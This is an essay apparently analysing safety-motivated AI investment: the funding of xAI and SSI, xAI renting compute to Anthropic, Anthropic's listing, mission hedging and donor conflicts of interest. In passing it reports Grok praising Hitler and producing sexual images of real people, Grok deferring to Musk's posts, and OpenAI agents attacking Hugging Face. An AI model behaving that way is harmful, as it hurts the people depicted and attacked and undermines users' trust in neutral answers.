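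Part of this is sensible, because people who oversee an AI need it to report truthfully what it knows and plans, and rewarding it for saying things it does not believe could make the AI harder to check. But understanding people does not make a system care about them. Biologists find mice interesting but still kill large numbers of them in experiments. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) defines truth-seeking as the "active, relentless pursuit of what is objectively true about reality", which leaves out human welfare.

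xAI also had trouble building what Musk described. In July 2025 users noticed that its chatbot, Grok 4, sometimes searched for Musk's own posts before answering questions about politics. xAI changed the model's instructions to stop this.

### Who paid for the two companies

| Date | Company | Sum | Value of the company | Investors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2023 | xAI | $135 million | $673 million | Not fully disclosed |
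| May 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | $24 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, Lightspeed and others |
| September 2024 | SSI | $1 billion | $5 billion | Andreessen Horowitz, Sequoia, DST Global and others |
| December 2024 | xAI | $6 billion | $50 billion | BlackRock, Fidelity, Sequoia and others |
| Spring 2025 | SSI | $2 billion | $30–32 billion | Greenoaks (lead) and others |
| Mid-2025 | xAI | $10 billion, half of it debt | Over $120 billion, including the social network X | SpaceX and others |
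| July 2026 | SSI | About $5 billion, by press accounts | Not disclosed | Nvidia |

Ordinary investors were willing to fund new AI companies by 2024. SSI's first round was eight times the size of Anthropic's Series A, and neither company had a product at the time. Mira Murati, who had also left OpenAI, raised $2 billion for her own start-up in 2025. These rounds support Tallinn's belief that venture firms will fund a company with a famous founder and a safety mission, but they all came after ChatGPT, so they are weak evidence of what investors would have done in 2021.

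Sequoia and Andreessen Horowitz invested in both xAI and SSI, and both firms also owned shares in OpenAI. Any one venture firm's investment had little counterfactual effect, and much of this money would probably have gone to other AI developers if Musk and Sutskever had not started companies.

Musk's own additionality was higher because he brought in money from businesses unrelated to AI. His rocket company, SpaceX, agreed to invest $2 billion in xAI in 2025 and bought the whole company in February 2026 at a valuation of $250 billion. SpaceX went public in June. Its AI division invested $16.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*. Without Musk, a rocket and satellite internet company would hardly have spent so much on AI.

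### xAI becomes Anthropic's landlord

xAI built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, in 122 days, partly by running gas turbines before it had permits for them. Tunguz, in *spacex s1 analysis*, puts its AI investment in 2025 at $12.7 billion, about a sixth of what Microsoft spent on AI and cloud computing. But the company could not make full use of what it bought. IBTimes UK's *'Can't Beat Them, Rent to Them'*, relaying The New York Times, reports that Colossus used less than half its capacity in 2025. Constantin (2026), in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*, cites a Bloomberg report of delays in the connections to other data centres and of mismatched chips.

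Anthropic, by contrast, was so short of chips in the spring of 2026 that it tightened limits on its subscribers at busy times of day, according to *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (Alderson, 2026). In May it agreed to rent capacity from SpaceX for $1.25 billion a month until May 2029, though either side can end the contract with 90 days' notice (prospectus quoted in Willison, 2026). The deal covers about 325,000 Nvidia chips, and one month's rent is two and a half times what Bankman-Fried invested in Anthropic.

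Google, the company Musk had wanted to counterbalance in 2015, signed a similar contract for $920 million a month from October. In August 2026 Musk renamed a staff group chat "Sell compute because we can't compete" (also reported in Udinmwen, 2026, *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*). In November the head of the AI division told employees that they were falling behind Anthropic. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* cites Bloomberg's finding that Anthropic supplied about 34.5% of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue. That is roughly $5 billion, or two-thirds of the AI division's revenue.

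Whether xAI sped up or slowed down AI development depends on whether chips were scarcer than buildings and electricity. If chips were scarcer, xAI's purchases left fewer for other developers, and the ones it left idle slowed the field down. Colossus 1 has more than 220,000 chips. If half of them sat idle for a year and other developers would have used them, the field lost as much computing as Anthropic now gets from SpaceX in four months. If buildings and electricity were scarcer, xAI sped the field up by constructing data centres faster than others could, although the benefit came late and went mostly to its rivals. The second case fits 2026 better, since Anthropic evidently could not find enough working capacity elsewhere.

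xAI's own models probably did less. None of the records on Epoch AI's index between GPT-4 and September 2026 belongs to Grok, and Musk testified that xAI had developed it partly by distillation, which means training a model on the output of another company's model, in this case OpenAI's. Musk's largest contribution to the frontier may therefore be the chips he rents to Anthropic. His company did compete for researchers. It began with 11 of them besides Musk, including former DeepMind staff, and employed more than 1,200 people by 2025. But all 11 had left by the end of March 2026.

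### Grok's record beside Google's and OpenAI's

xAI published a draft safety policy in February 2025, promised a final version within three months and took six. It released Grok 4 in the meantime without a safety report, which researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic publicly criticised. Google and OpenAI were not blameless. Google had published its report on Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after the model came out, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without one. But xAI left out the report for its most capable model, and supplied it only in August.

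The final policy sets numerical limits, which make it more specific in places than its rivals' policies. Before releasing a model, xAI wants it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 requests for dangerous help, and to lie less than half the time on a test that pressures it to contradict its beliefs. The second limit is lenient for a company that bases its safety case on truthfulness. The policy also focuses on how a model behaves when asked for help, whereas Anthropic's and OpenAI's original policies depended on what a model could do.

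In its summer 2025 ratings of AI companies' safety practices, the Future of Life Institute gave Anthropic a C+, OpenAI a C, Google DeepMind a C− and xAI a D. Musk had once given the institute $10 million, so it had no obvious reason to grade his company harshly.

Grok's public failures fit the low grade. In July 2025, days after Musk announced that xAI had improved it, the chatbot praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". From December, people used it to make sexual images of real women and children. In January, xAI responded by limiting image generation on X to paying subscribers but kept it free in Grok's own app. Google had reacted much more strongly to a less serious failure in February 2024, when its Gemini chatbot produced historically absurd images, which Musk mocked as political correctness. Google stopped Gemini from generating images of people for about six months.

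SpaceX warned investors about Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes and set aside about $530 million for probable legal losses, partly over sexual images, according to Particle News' *spacex tells investors groks loose guardrails create legal risk*. A group of non-profits had warned that xAI's poor safety record could become a liability for shareholders, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

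These failures harmed people, but they are not the kind of catastrophe Musk feared Google would cause. By that standard, OpenAI had the worst known accident, when its agents attacked Hugging Face. xAI has disclosed nothing comparable, but it also publishes less about its internal tests, so the lack of disclosure is only weak evidence that nothing similar happened.

I know of no safety practice that OpenAI or Google copied from xAI. A careless competitor can even weaken other companies' promises, since Anthropic and OpenAI both allowed themselves to lower their safeguards in response to one, though neither is known to have done so because of Grok. Musk did help in other ways. He supported SB 1047 when most of the industry opposed it, and xAI signed the safety chapter of the European Union's code of practice, while Meta refused to sign any of the code.

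Musk may also have affected how OpenAI restructured. In February 2025, xAI and other investors offered $97.4 billion for the assets of OpenAI's non-profit. OpenAI refused, but the bid made it harder to argue that the non-profit should accept a small stake in exchange for giving up control. The attorneys general were already examining the question, so the non-profit might have kept as much without Musk's bid.

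### Safe Superintelligence and its single product

Sutskever's plan was almost the reverse of Musk's. He and his co-founders, Daniel Gross, an investor who had worked on AI at Apple, and Daniel Levy, a former OpenAI researcher, promised that SSI would sell nothing until it had built a safe superintelligence. In their launch statement, they said this would protect the company's work from short-term commercial pressure. They also intended to advance AI's capabilities as fast as possible while keeping safety ahead.

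SSI has no customers pressing it to release products quickly. OpenAI and Anthropic both hurried releases or weakened promises while competing for sales, and SSI's founders had watched this happen at OpenAI. But without products, SSI learns nothing from public use. Hassabis has pointed out that millions of users find faults that a developer's own tests miss. Governments and rivals would also have no warning of what SSI could do. Fudenberg and Koh's model suggests that this kind of secrecy makes restraint harder.

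SSI was unusually secretive. In 2025 it discouraged its 20 or so employees from mentioning it on their LinkedIn profiles, and job candidates had to leave their phones in a signal-blocking box, according to JNS's *Israel-raised pioneer’s Safe Superintelligence startup raises $2b*. Sutskever told associates that he had found a "different mountain to climb" from OpenAI's. Few outsiders knew what he was working on, so investors were paying for his reputation.

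Meta tried to buy SSI, but Sutskever refused. That summer, Gross left for Meta and Sutskever took over as chief executive. The refusal is some evidence that he cared about the plan, though he may also have expected the shares to be worth more later.

Sutskever's strategy also began to shift. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he said that making models larger had driven progress from 2020 to 2025 but that AI was returning to an age of research. His main complaint about current models, as summarised in 机器之心's *Ilya新模型要来了？* (2026), is that they generalise much less well than people do. He also told Patel that SSI might release something before reaching superintelligence after all, both because the work could take longer than he had expected and because he had come to think that people needed to see powerful AI to prepare for it.

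By July 2026 SSI wanted more chips. *Ilya Sutskever’s Safe Superintelligence Inc. and NVIDIA Announce Long-Term Strategic Partnership* (2026) quotes Sutskever as saying SSI had "research that is worthy of scaling up". Nvidia's investment would let SSI increase its computing power tenfold within 12 months, according to *Nvidia invests in Sutskever's SSI to 10x its compute* (Dina, 2026). Globes' *SSI could be set to unveil revolutionary language model* puts the investment at about $5 billion and says much of it will probably return to Nvidia as payment for chips. A chip maker gains from having more AI developers to sell to, and this is the proliferation that worried Tallinn.

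Globes also reported in August that investors were pressing Sutskever for a product. Gavin Baker, who runs one of the funds behind SSI, said that it planned to release its first model that month. SSI seems not to have released it by early December. Rumours described a model that could keep learning from what it read by changing its own parameters, which today's models do not do after training.

Globes' *השקעה מאנבידיה ומועד השקה* reports that some experts expect such a model to be safer, because they believe SSI has found a way to stop it from forgetting its restraints as it learns. I am more doubtful, because leading developers' safety policies rely on testing a model before release, and those tests would be less informative if the model could change substantially afterwards. SSI has published no research that would settle the matter. California's SB 53 does not require it to publish a safety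 framework either, because that requirement applies only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

SSI has added little to the competition for staff and chips so far. It had just over 50 employees in August 2026, and Nvidia's $5 billion would cover only four months of Anthropic's rent to SpaceX. SSI's effect on the pace of AI depends mostly on whether Sutskever's idea works and how soon others would have found it. A credible rumour about the idea could also do some of the harm of a release by spurring rivals, as talk of Anthropic's unreleased chatbot may have spurred OpenAI in 2022.

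Safe Superintelligence (SSI) has not given rivals any safety technique to copy. In May 2024, days after Sutskever left, OpenAI dissolved the team he had co-led on controlling superintelligent AI, but SSI did not exist yet and could not have caused this.

### Can a stated motive predict conduct?

Musk and Sutskever both said they feared what the leading developers would do, but their companies behaved very differently. xAI released a chatbot eight months after its founding and marketed its loose restrictions as a feature, while SSI has sold nothing in more than two years. An investor who knew only that both founders were worried about safety could not have predicted which company would take which approach.

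Musk's earlier conduct was a better guide to how he would run xAI. In 2017 he had asked for majority ownership and initial control of OpenAI while warning that nobody should control AI alone. xAI began as a public benefit corporation but had given up that status by May 2024, while Musk was accusing OpenAI of abandoning its mission. Since SpaceX's listing he has held about 82% of its votes, and his special shares let him elect a majority of its directors. No outside trust or non-profit board can stop him from releasing a model.

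Sutskever's record is harder to interpret. He helped dismiss Altman in 2023 at great risk to his own position, then signed the employees' letter demanding Altman's return. SSI has kept its promise about products longer than a cynic might have predicted, but doing so has been fairly easy, because investors supplied billions of dollars anyway and the company may have had nothing ready to sell. The promise would be much harder to keep if SSI needed another $5 billion for chips and had a model that customers wanted.

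## Anthropic's stock market listing and the money it made for AI safety

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026, after the company sold new shares to the public at $83 each, valuing it at about $1.5 trillion. Tallinn has described his policy as, roughly, "invest in AI and spend the proceeds on AI safety". He had been unable to carry out the second part with his Anthropic investment for five and a half years.

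The listing also raised more than $80 billion for Anthropic itself, according to a New York Times article quoted in *One of Anthropic’s Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026). That is about five times the estimated value of Tallinn's stake, and Anthropic can spend it immediately. Zvi, who went through the prospectus line by line, puts the company's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion.

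### What the shares are worth

Tallinn has not published the size of his stake. Forbes's two estimates are slightly inconsistent, since 1.15% of $1.5 trillion would be about $17 billion, not $15.6 billion. They may count the company's shares differently. Äripäev's *Anthropicu IPO kasvatas Jaan Tallinna vara üle 15 miljardi* (2026) puts his total fortune at about €15.5 billion and notes that estimates of the Anthropic stake differ by billions of euros. By any of these estimates, his investment of roughly $60 million has become one of the largest sums anyone has ever intended for AI safety.

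The seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their equity. An Associated Press report on KSL values that promise at $112 billion at the offer price, which implies that each founder owns about $20 billion of shares on average. In March 2026, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion, Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* valued the same promise at $37.8 billion. The estimate nearly tripled in eight months and could also fall quickly, so charities would be unwise to budget for the money yet.

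| Holder | Value at $83 a share | What the holder has promised | Reserved for AI safety |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallinn | About $15.6 billion | To spend the proceeds of his AI investments on safety | By his stated policy, yes |
| A non-profit chosen by Moskovitz and Tuna | Billions, exact size undisclosed | The couple will not profit personally | Unknown |
| Seven founders | $112 billion | To donate 80% of their equity | No |
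| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | $75 billion | To use 5% of the company's shares for the public good | No |
| Employees, with company matching | Perhaps $110 billion | To donate the shares they have pledged | No |

The Straits Times' *Anthropic to commit 5% stake to new ‘public benefit fund’* reports that about 20% of Anthropic's shares will go to public purposes. Subtracting the fund's 5% and the founders' share of about 7.5% leaves about 7.5% for employees' pledges and the shares Anthropic adds to them.

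### Pledged, given, and given to AI safety

Almost none of this money has reached a charity. The founders' pledges are not legally binding. The Public Benefit Fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, so putting shares into it gives nothing away until the fund makes a grant. The fund can receive another 2% of Anthropic's shares each time Anthropic's value rises by 50%, but only if the board agrees, and Anthropic has not disclosed the starting value. In October the fund still needed shareholders' approval, according to The News International's *Anthropic pledges 5% of shares to new public benefit fund*.

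AP's *Anthropic commits 5% of its stock to a new ‘public benefit’ fund* (2026) reports that about half the staff take part in the company's programme to match employees' share pledges. Some early employees reportedly got three shares from the company for each one they pledged, while newer staff get one. Zvi found another incentive to pledge in the prospectus, which gives employees votes on certain special matters almost entirely in proportion to the shares they have pledged.

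Many of these shares are meant for donor-advised funds, charitable accounts whose owners recommend grants over time. Donors cannot take such a gift back, but the law sets no deadline for the money to reach a working charity. One donor adviser estimates that employees' charitable accounts raised about $250 million when Anthropic let staff sell some shares in early 2026. That is well under 1% of what employees and the company now seem to have promised. Most employees cannot sell or give away the bulk of their shares until spring 2027.

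Some of the money will go to causes other than AI safety. Anthropic has suggested that its fund might make payments to particular groups of people or help workers whose jobs AI changes. In June the company promised $150 million for Claude Corps, which will teach charities to use AI by placing 1,000 fellows in them. The charities also get free Claude credits, according to AP's *Anthropic announces ‘Claude Corps’ to teach nonprofits to use AI more effectively* (2026), so the programme is partly a way of finding customers. At least one founder plans to give to the Trump Accounts savings scheme for children. Donors who follow effective altruist advice may choose malaria nets or animal welfare, and Coefficient Giving itself raised its commitment to the global health charity evaluator GiveWell to $1 billion in July.

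These may be excellent causes, but funding them does not offset any danger that investing in Anthropic created. Of the holders in the table, only Tallinn has a stated policy of spending the money on AI safety. His giving before the listing was much smaller. Grants listed by the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which he supports, grew from $16 million in 2022 to $41 million in 2024, and he says about half of his giving does not appear there. He said the difficulty of selling shares and the price of cryptocurrency limited his giving, so his Anthropic shares had probably funded very little of it.

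### Why a worried donor might want AI shares

Roth Tran (2017) showed in *Divest, Disregard, or Double Down?* that a charity can sometimes do better by investing more in companies whose activities it opposes, which ethical investors usually avoid. If such a company earns most when the problem is worst, its shares provide money when the charity most needs it. Roth Tran called this mission hedging. *When to diversify?* explains the broader term, mission-correlated investing, as arranging to have more money when money does more good.

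Suppose a donor has $10 million and thinks AI is equally likely to advance quickly or slowly. Suppose also that a dollar of safety work does three times as much good if AI advances quickly. Ordinary shares would grow to $20 million either way. AI shares would grow to $35 million if AI advances quickly and shrink to $5 million if it advances slowly, which also averages $20 million.

| | Fast progress | Slow progress | Average money | Average good done |
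|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary shares | $20 million | $20 million | $20 million | 40 |
| AI shares | $35 million | $5 million | $20 million | 55 |

The last column counts $1 million spent during slow progress as one unit of good. AI shares give (35 × 3 + 5 × 1)/2 = 55 units and ordinary shares give (20 × 3 + 20 × 1)/2 = 40. The donor does 38% more good with AI shares, even though both kinds of shares have the same expected value in dollars.

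That advantage depends on being able to sell in time. Ordinary shares can be sold on any working day, but shares in a private company cannot. In the example, the two choices are equally good if there is a 29% chance that fast AI arrives before the donor can use the money from the AI shares. If the chance is higher, the donor should have bought ordinary shares. In 2021, someone who thought dangerous AI might be five years away should have put the chance above 29%.

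The value of the shares also has to rise with AI progress, and Tallinn's own investments show how weak that link can be. Google bought his DeepMind stake in 2014 for about $6.5 million, so it earned him nothing from the boom of the 2020s. If Anthropic had failed while OpenAI succeeded, AI would have advanced quickly and his Anthropic shares would have been worthless.

*Philanthropists Probably Shouldn't Mission-Hedge AI Progress* compares AI shares with the portfolio that offers the best return for its risk, bought partly with borrowed money. The hedge usually does worse, because a donor willing to take as much risk as AI shares involve could normally earn a higher average return elsewhere, whereas the example above assumes that the averages are equal. Hedging looks better if the shares are very volatile and closely tied to AI progress. Anthropic's shares were certainly volatile, but a 260-fold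 gain does not prove that the reasoning was sound in 2021, when Tallinn reportedly did not expect a profit.

A newer problem is that many safety donors now own the same shares. If Anthropic does well, they all become rich at once, and the best projects become fully funded. Suppose this lowers the value of an extra dollar during fast progress from three units to half a unit. Ordinary shares would then score 15 and AI shares 11.25. AI shares would no longer work as a hedge, because they would pay out when the field has too much money rather than too little. As a group, donors would do better to sell some of their Anthropic shares once they can and hold other assets.

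### Profits against lost time

Mission hedging is easiest to defend when the purchase does not affect the problem. Buying listed shares from another shareholder gives the company no cash, but Anthropic's Series A investors gave it cash directly, and their backing may also have helped it attract staff.

Tallinn's profit is so large that this objection needs a large speed-up to succeed on its own. Suppose his investment brought dangerous AI forward by two weeks, which is well above what his low additionality suggests. At $1 billion a year, the safety field spends about $38 million in two weeks. His stake is worth 400 times that. Even if the new money were only a tenth as useful as current spending, and half of it came too late, it would fund the equivalent of more than nine months of current work.

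Tallinn's profit also counts for most if Anthropic didn't need his money, because another investor would then have bought the shares and kept the gains. In that case, his claim to have influenced Anthropic's growth is also at its weakest.

But money can only partly make up for lost time. Governments, courts and the public also lose the two weeks, and paying safety researchers more does not make a legislature act sooner. Some research has to happen in sequence, so ten teams cannot finish a five-year experiment in six months. And if Anthropic made the race more intense, it may have raised the risk in ways that no number of extra research grants would offset. The calculation favours Tallinn only if he gives most of the money away, recipients use it reasonably well, and more time remains than he thinks.

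### How much the field can use

In 2026, Tallinn told the physicist Steve Hsu on the podcast Manifold that the world almost certainly spends less than $1 billion a year on AI safety, compared with about $1 trillion on AI infrastructure. He added that the safety figure depends on what counts as AI safety. His stake alone could double the field's annual spending for 15 years, or make it six times as large for three years.

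Spending so much money well depends on grantmakers, the people who find and judge projects. Coefficient Giving had three investigators on its technical AI safety team in late 2025. As the team tripled in size, its grants grew from $40 million to more than $140 million a year, and it estimated that the good done per dollar stayed about the same. A lack of staff time, rather than a lack of worthwhile projects, had evidently limited its earlier grantmaking.

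So each investigator handled about $47 million a year. Distributing Tallinn's stake over three years at that rate would take about 110 investigators, but by one estimate only 30 to 60 people in the world did this work seriously in early 2026. Funders could train more investigators or make larger grants to organisations they already know, and either is easier over ten years than over two.

Safety researchers could spend much larger sums on computing power, and AI agents can now do some of the research, so money may produce results faster than it used to. However, a good part of any grant spent this way would go to the companies that sell the models and chips, including Anthropic. Some of the profits from AI would then help fund the race to develop it.

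The last large promise of money for these causes came from Bankman-Fried's Future Fund. In 2022 people left their jobs to start AI safety organisations, expecting grants from the fund, but it collapsed with FTX a few months later. Jeff Kaufman, a director at the biosecurity group SecureBio, told Transformer that gifts from Anthropic's staff would be safer, because the staff earned their shares legitimately and creditors could not demand the money back. Kaufman had also argued that if donations are going to rise sharply, a dollar given beforehand is worth more than a dollar given afterwards. That gives donors who own no Anthropic shares a reason to give early.

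David Callahan, who founded the news site Inside Philanthropy, told Transformer that many rich donors give modestly or not at all in their early years of wealth because they are busy. The historian Benjamin Soskis thinks the sense of "extreme peril" around AI could lead this generation of donors to give sooner, according to KSL. If so, the months between the listing and spring 2027 are the time to hire and train grantmakers.

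### Can grantees judge Anthropic freely?

A non-profit that tests AI models and depends on gifts of Anthropic shares could lose income if it reports that a new Claude model is dangerous, because the share price may fall. That risk can influence what it reports even if nobody at Anthropic threatens it.

Which groups donors choose to fund could matter more than pressure on any one recipient. People who work at Anthropic mostly believe that a careful company can build powerful AI safely, and will naturally give to groups that agree. Transformer expects evaluators, alignment researchers and designers of practical rules to do well, and groups such as PauseAI and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) to receive little. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, has accused Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund her organisation because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. The refusal alone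 does not establish that, since Coefficient could doubt that her methods work. But applicants have few alternatives when one funder supplies more than half of philanthropic spending on AI safety, as the foundation of Coefficient's main donor reportedly did in early 2025.

Anthropic's safety policy says that outside reviewers should have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the work on the policy's February 2026 version, has said that Anthropic employees "could be a major source of donations" for the non-profits that might do the reviewing. A reviewer who owns no Anthropic shares could therefore still depend on donations from people who do.

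Organisations handle this differently. METR refuses money from AI companies, their executives and the people it works with on major decisions about risk, and says it has been even stricter in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI developers. In March, Transformer found no published policy from MIRI, the Center for AI Safety or FAR AI on gifts from developers' employees. Transformer also has a stake in the question, since it discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving.

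Leif Wenar, a Stanford philosopher and severe critic of effective altruism, trusts Anthropic's employees to keep most of their promises. He would like them to spend their donations on improving their own industry, which they understand better than global poverty. But he warns that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky, and that companies will find it hard to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is accountable.

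Another reply is that several thousand employees will not all think alike and could end the field's dependence on one funder. Coefficient has itself asked for more donors to correct its blind spots. The argument is good only if employees make up their own minds, and it is tempting for busy people with little experience of giving to leave the decision to the same few advisers.

Critics outside the field object to the donors' power. Bella DeVaan of the Institute for Policy Studies told AP that the public, not AI companies, should define what the companies' altruism is for. Shultz (2026), in *With Anthropic’s IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad*, argues that effective altruists think they know better than everyone else where wealth should go. METR's rules would not satisfy either critic, because the rules protect a test's integrity but give the public no say over what gets funded.

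Donors could remove much of the narrower conflict by selling their shares before they give and promising several years of funding at once. An evaluator that has already received its grant loses nothing if Anthropic's share price falls. It may still worry about the next grant, so evaluators that decide whether a model is safe to release should probably take no money from these donors.

Anthropic's staff face a version of the same problem. Fortune (2026), citing Axios, reports that Anthropic asks job candidates how they would feel if the company gave up its AI ambitions for safety reasons and the shares became worthless. One person recalled admitting they would not be happy.

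### What Moskovitz and Tallinn think now

Moskovitz and Tuna moved their Anthropic shares to a non-profit in early 2025 so that they would not profit personally from selling them. Their spokesman would not name the non-profit, so outsiders cannot tell which groups the shares will fund or whether those groups also evaluate Anthropic.

Moskovitz, who also served as a non-voting observer on Anthropic's board, told The New York Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing". Jacobine reports that, on the day of the listing, he said AI was moving too fast and that Anthropic and every other frontier developer should slow down. This is some evidence that the investment has not silenced him. It is also evidence that being an early investor and a board observer did not get him what he wanted.

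Tallinn reached a similar view earlier. In 2023 he told Semafor that "Plan A failed", complaining that AI companies worried in private but avoided taking any steps in public. He already wanted governments to cap the computing power used to train a model. In his 2026 conversation with Hsu, he praised Anthropic for holding back Mythos and hoped this would ease the pressure on its rivals. Asked whether he had helped bring about that decision, he answered "not directly". He explained that each stakeholder has less say as the company grows, and that events move too quickly for someone who does not live nearby to follow.

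Later that year he told the BBC that there should be a global moratorium on training new AI models. According to Hindustan Times, he expects human extinction within the next few years if governments do not act. A moratorium would probably cut the value of his shares by billions of dollars, so he is arguing against his financial interest. His hedge would still work, though, because safety work would need less money if training stopped.

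Tallinn's forecast is harder to reconcile with the other half of his policy. If only a few years remain, he has to sell, find recipients and see results within that time, and he must wait several months before he can sell anything. Much of the other money could not pay for the political campaign that a moratorium would need, because Anthropic has ruled out political giving and lobbying by its Public Benefit Fund, and American law bars donor-advised funds and private foundations from supporting candidates. Individuals can still give directly, and by March 2026 Anthropic's employees had given $401,250 to four politicians' campaigns. The company had also given $20 million to a group that backs candidates who favour AI safety regulation, but the regulation Anthropic supports is much milder than what Tallinn now wants.
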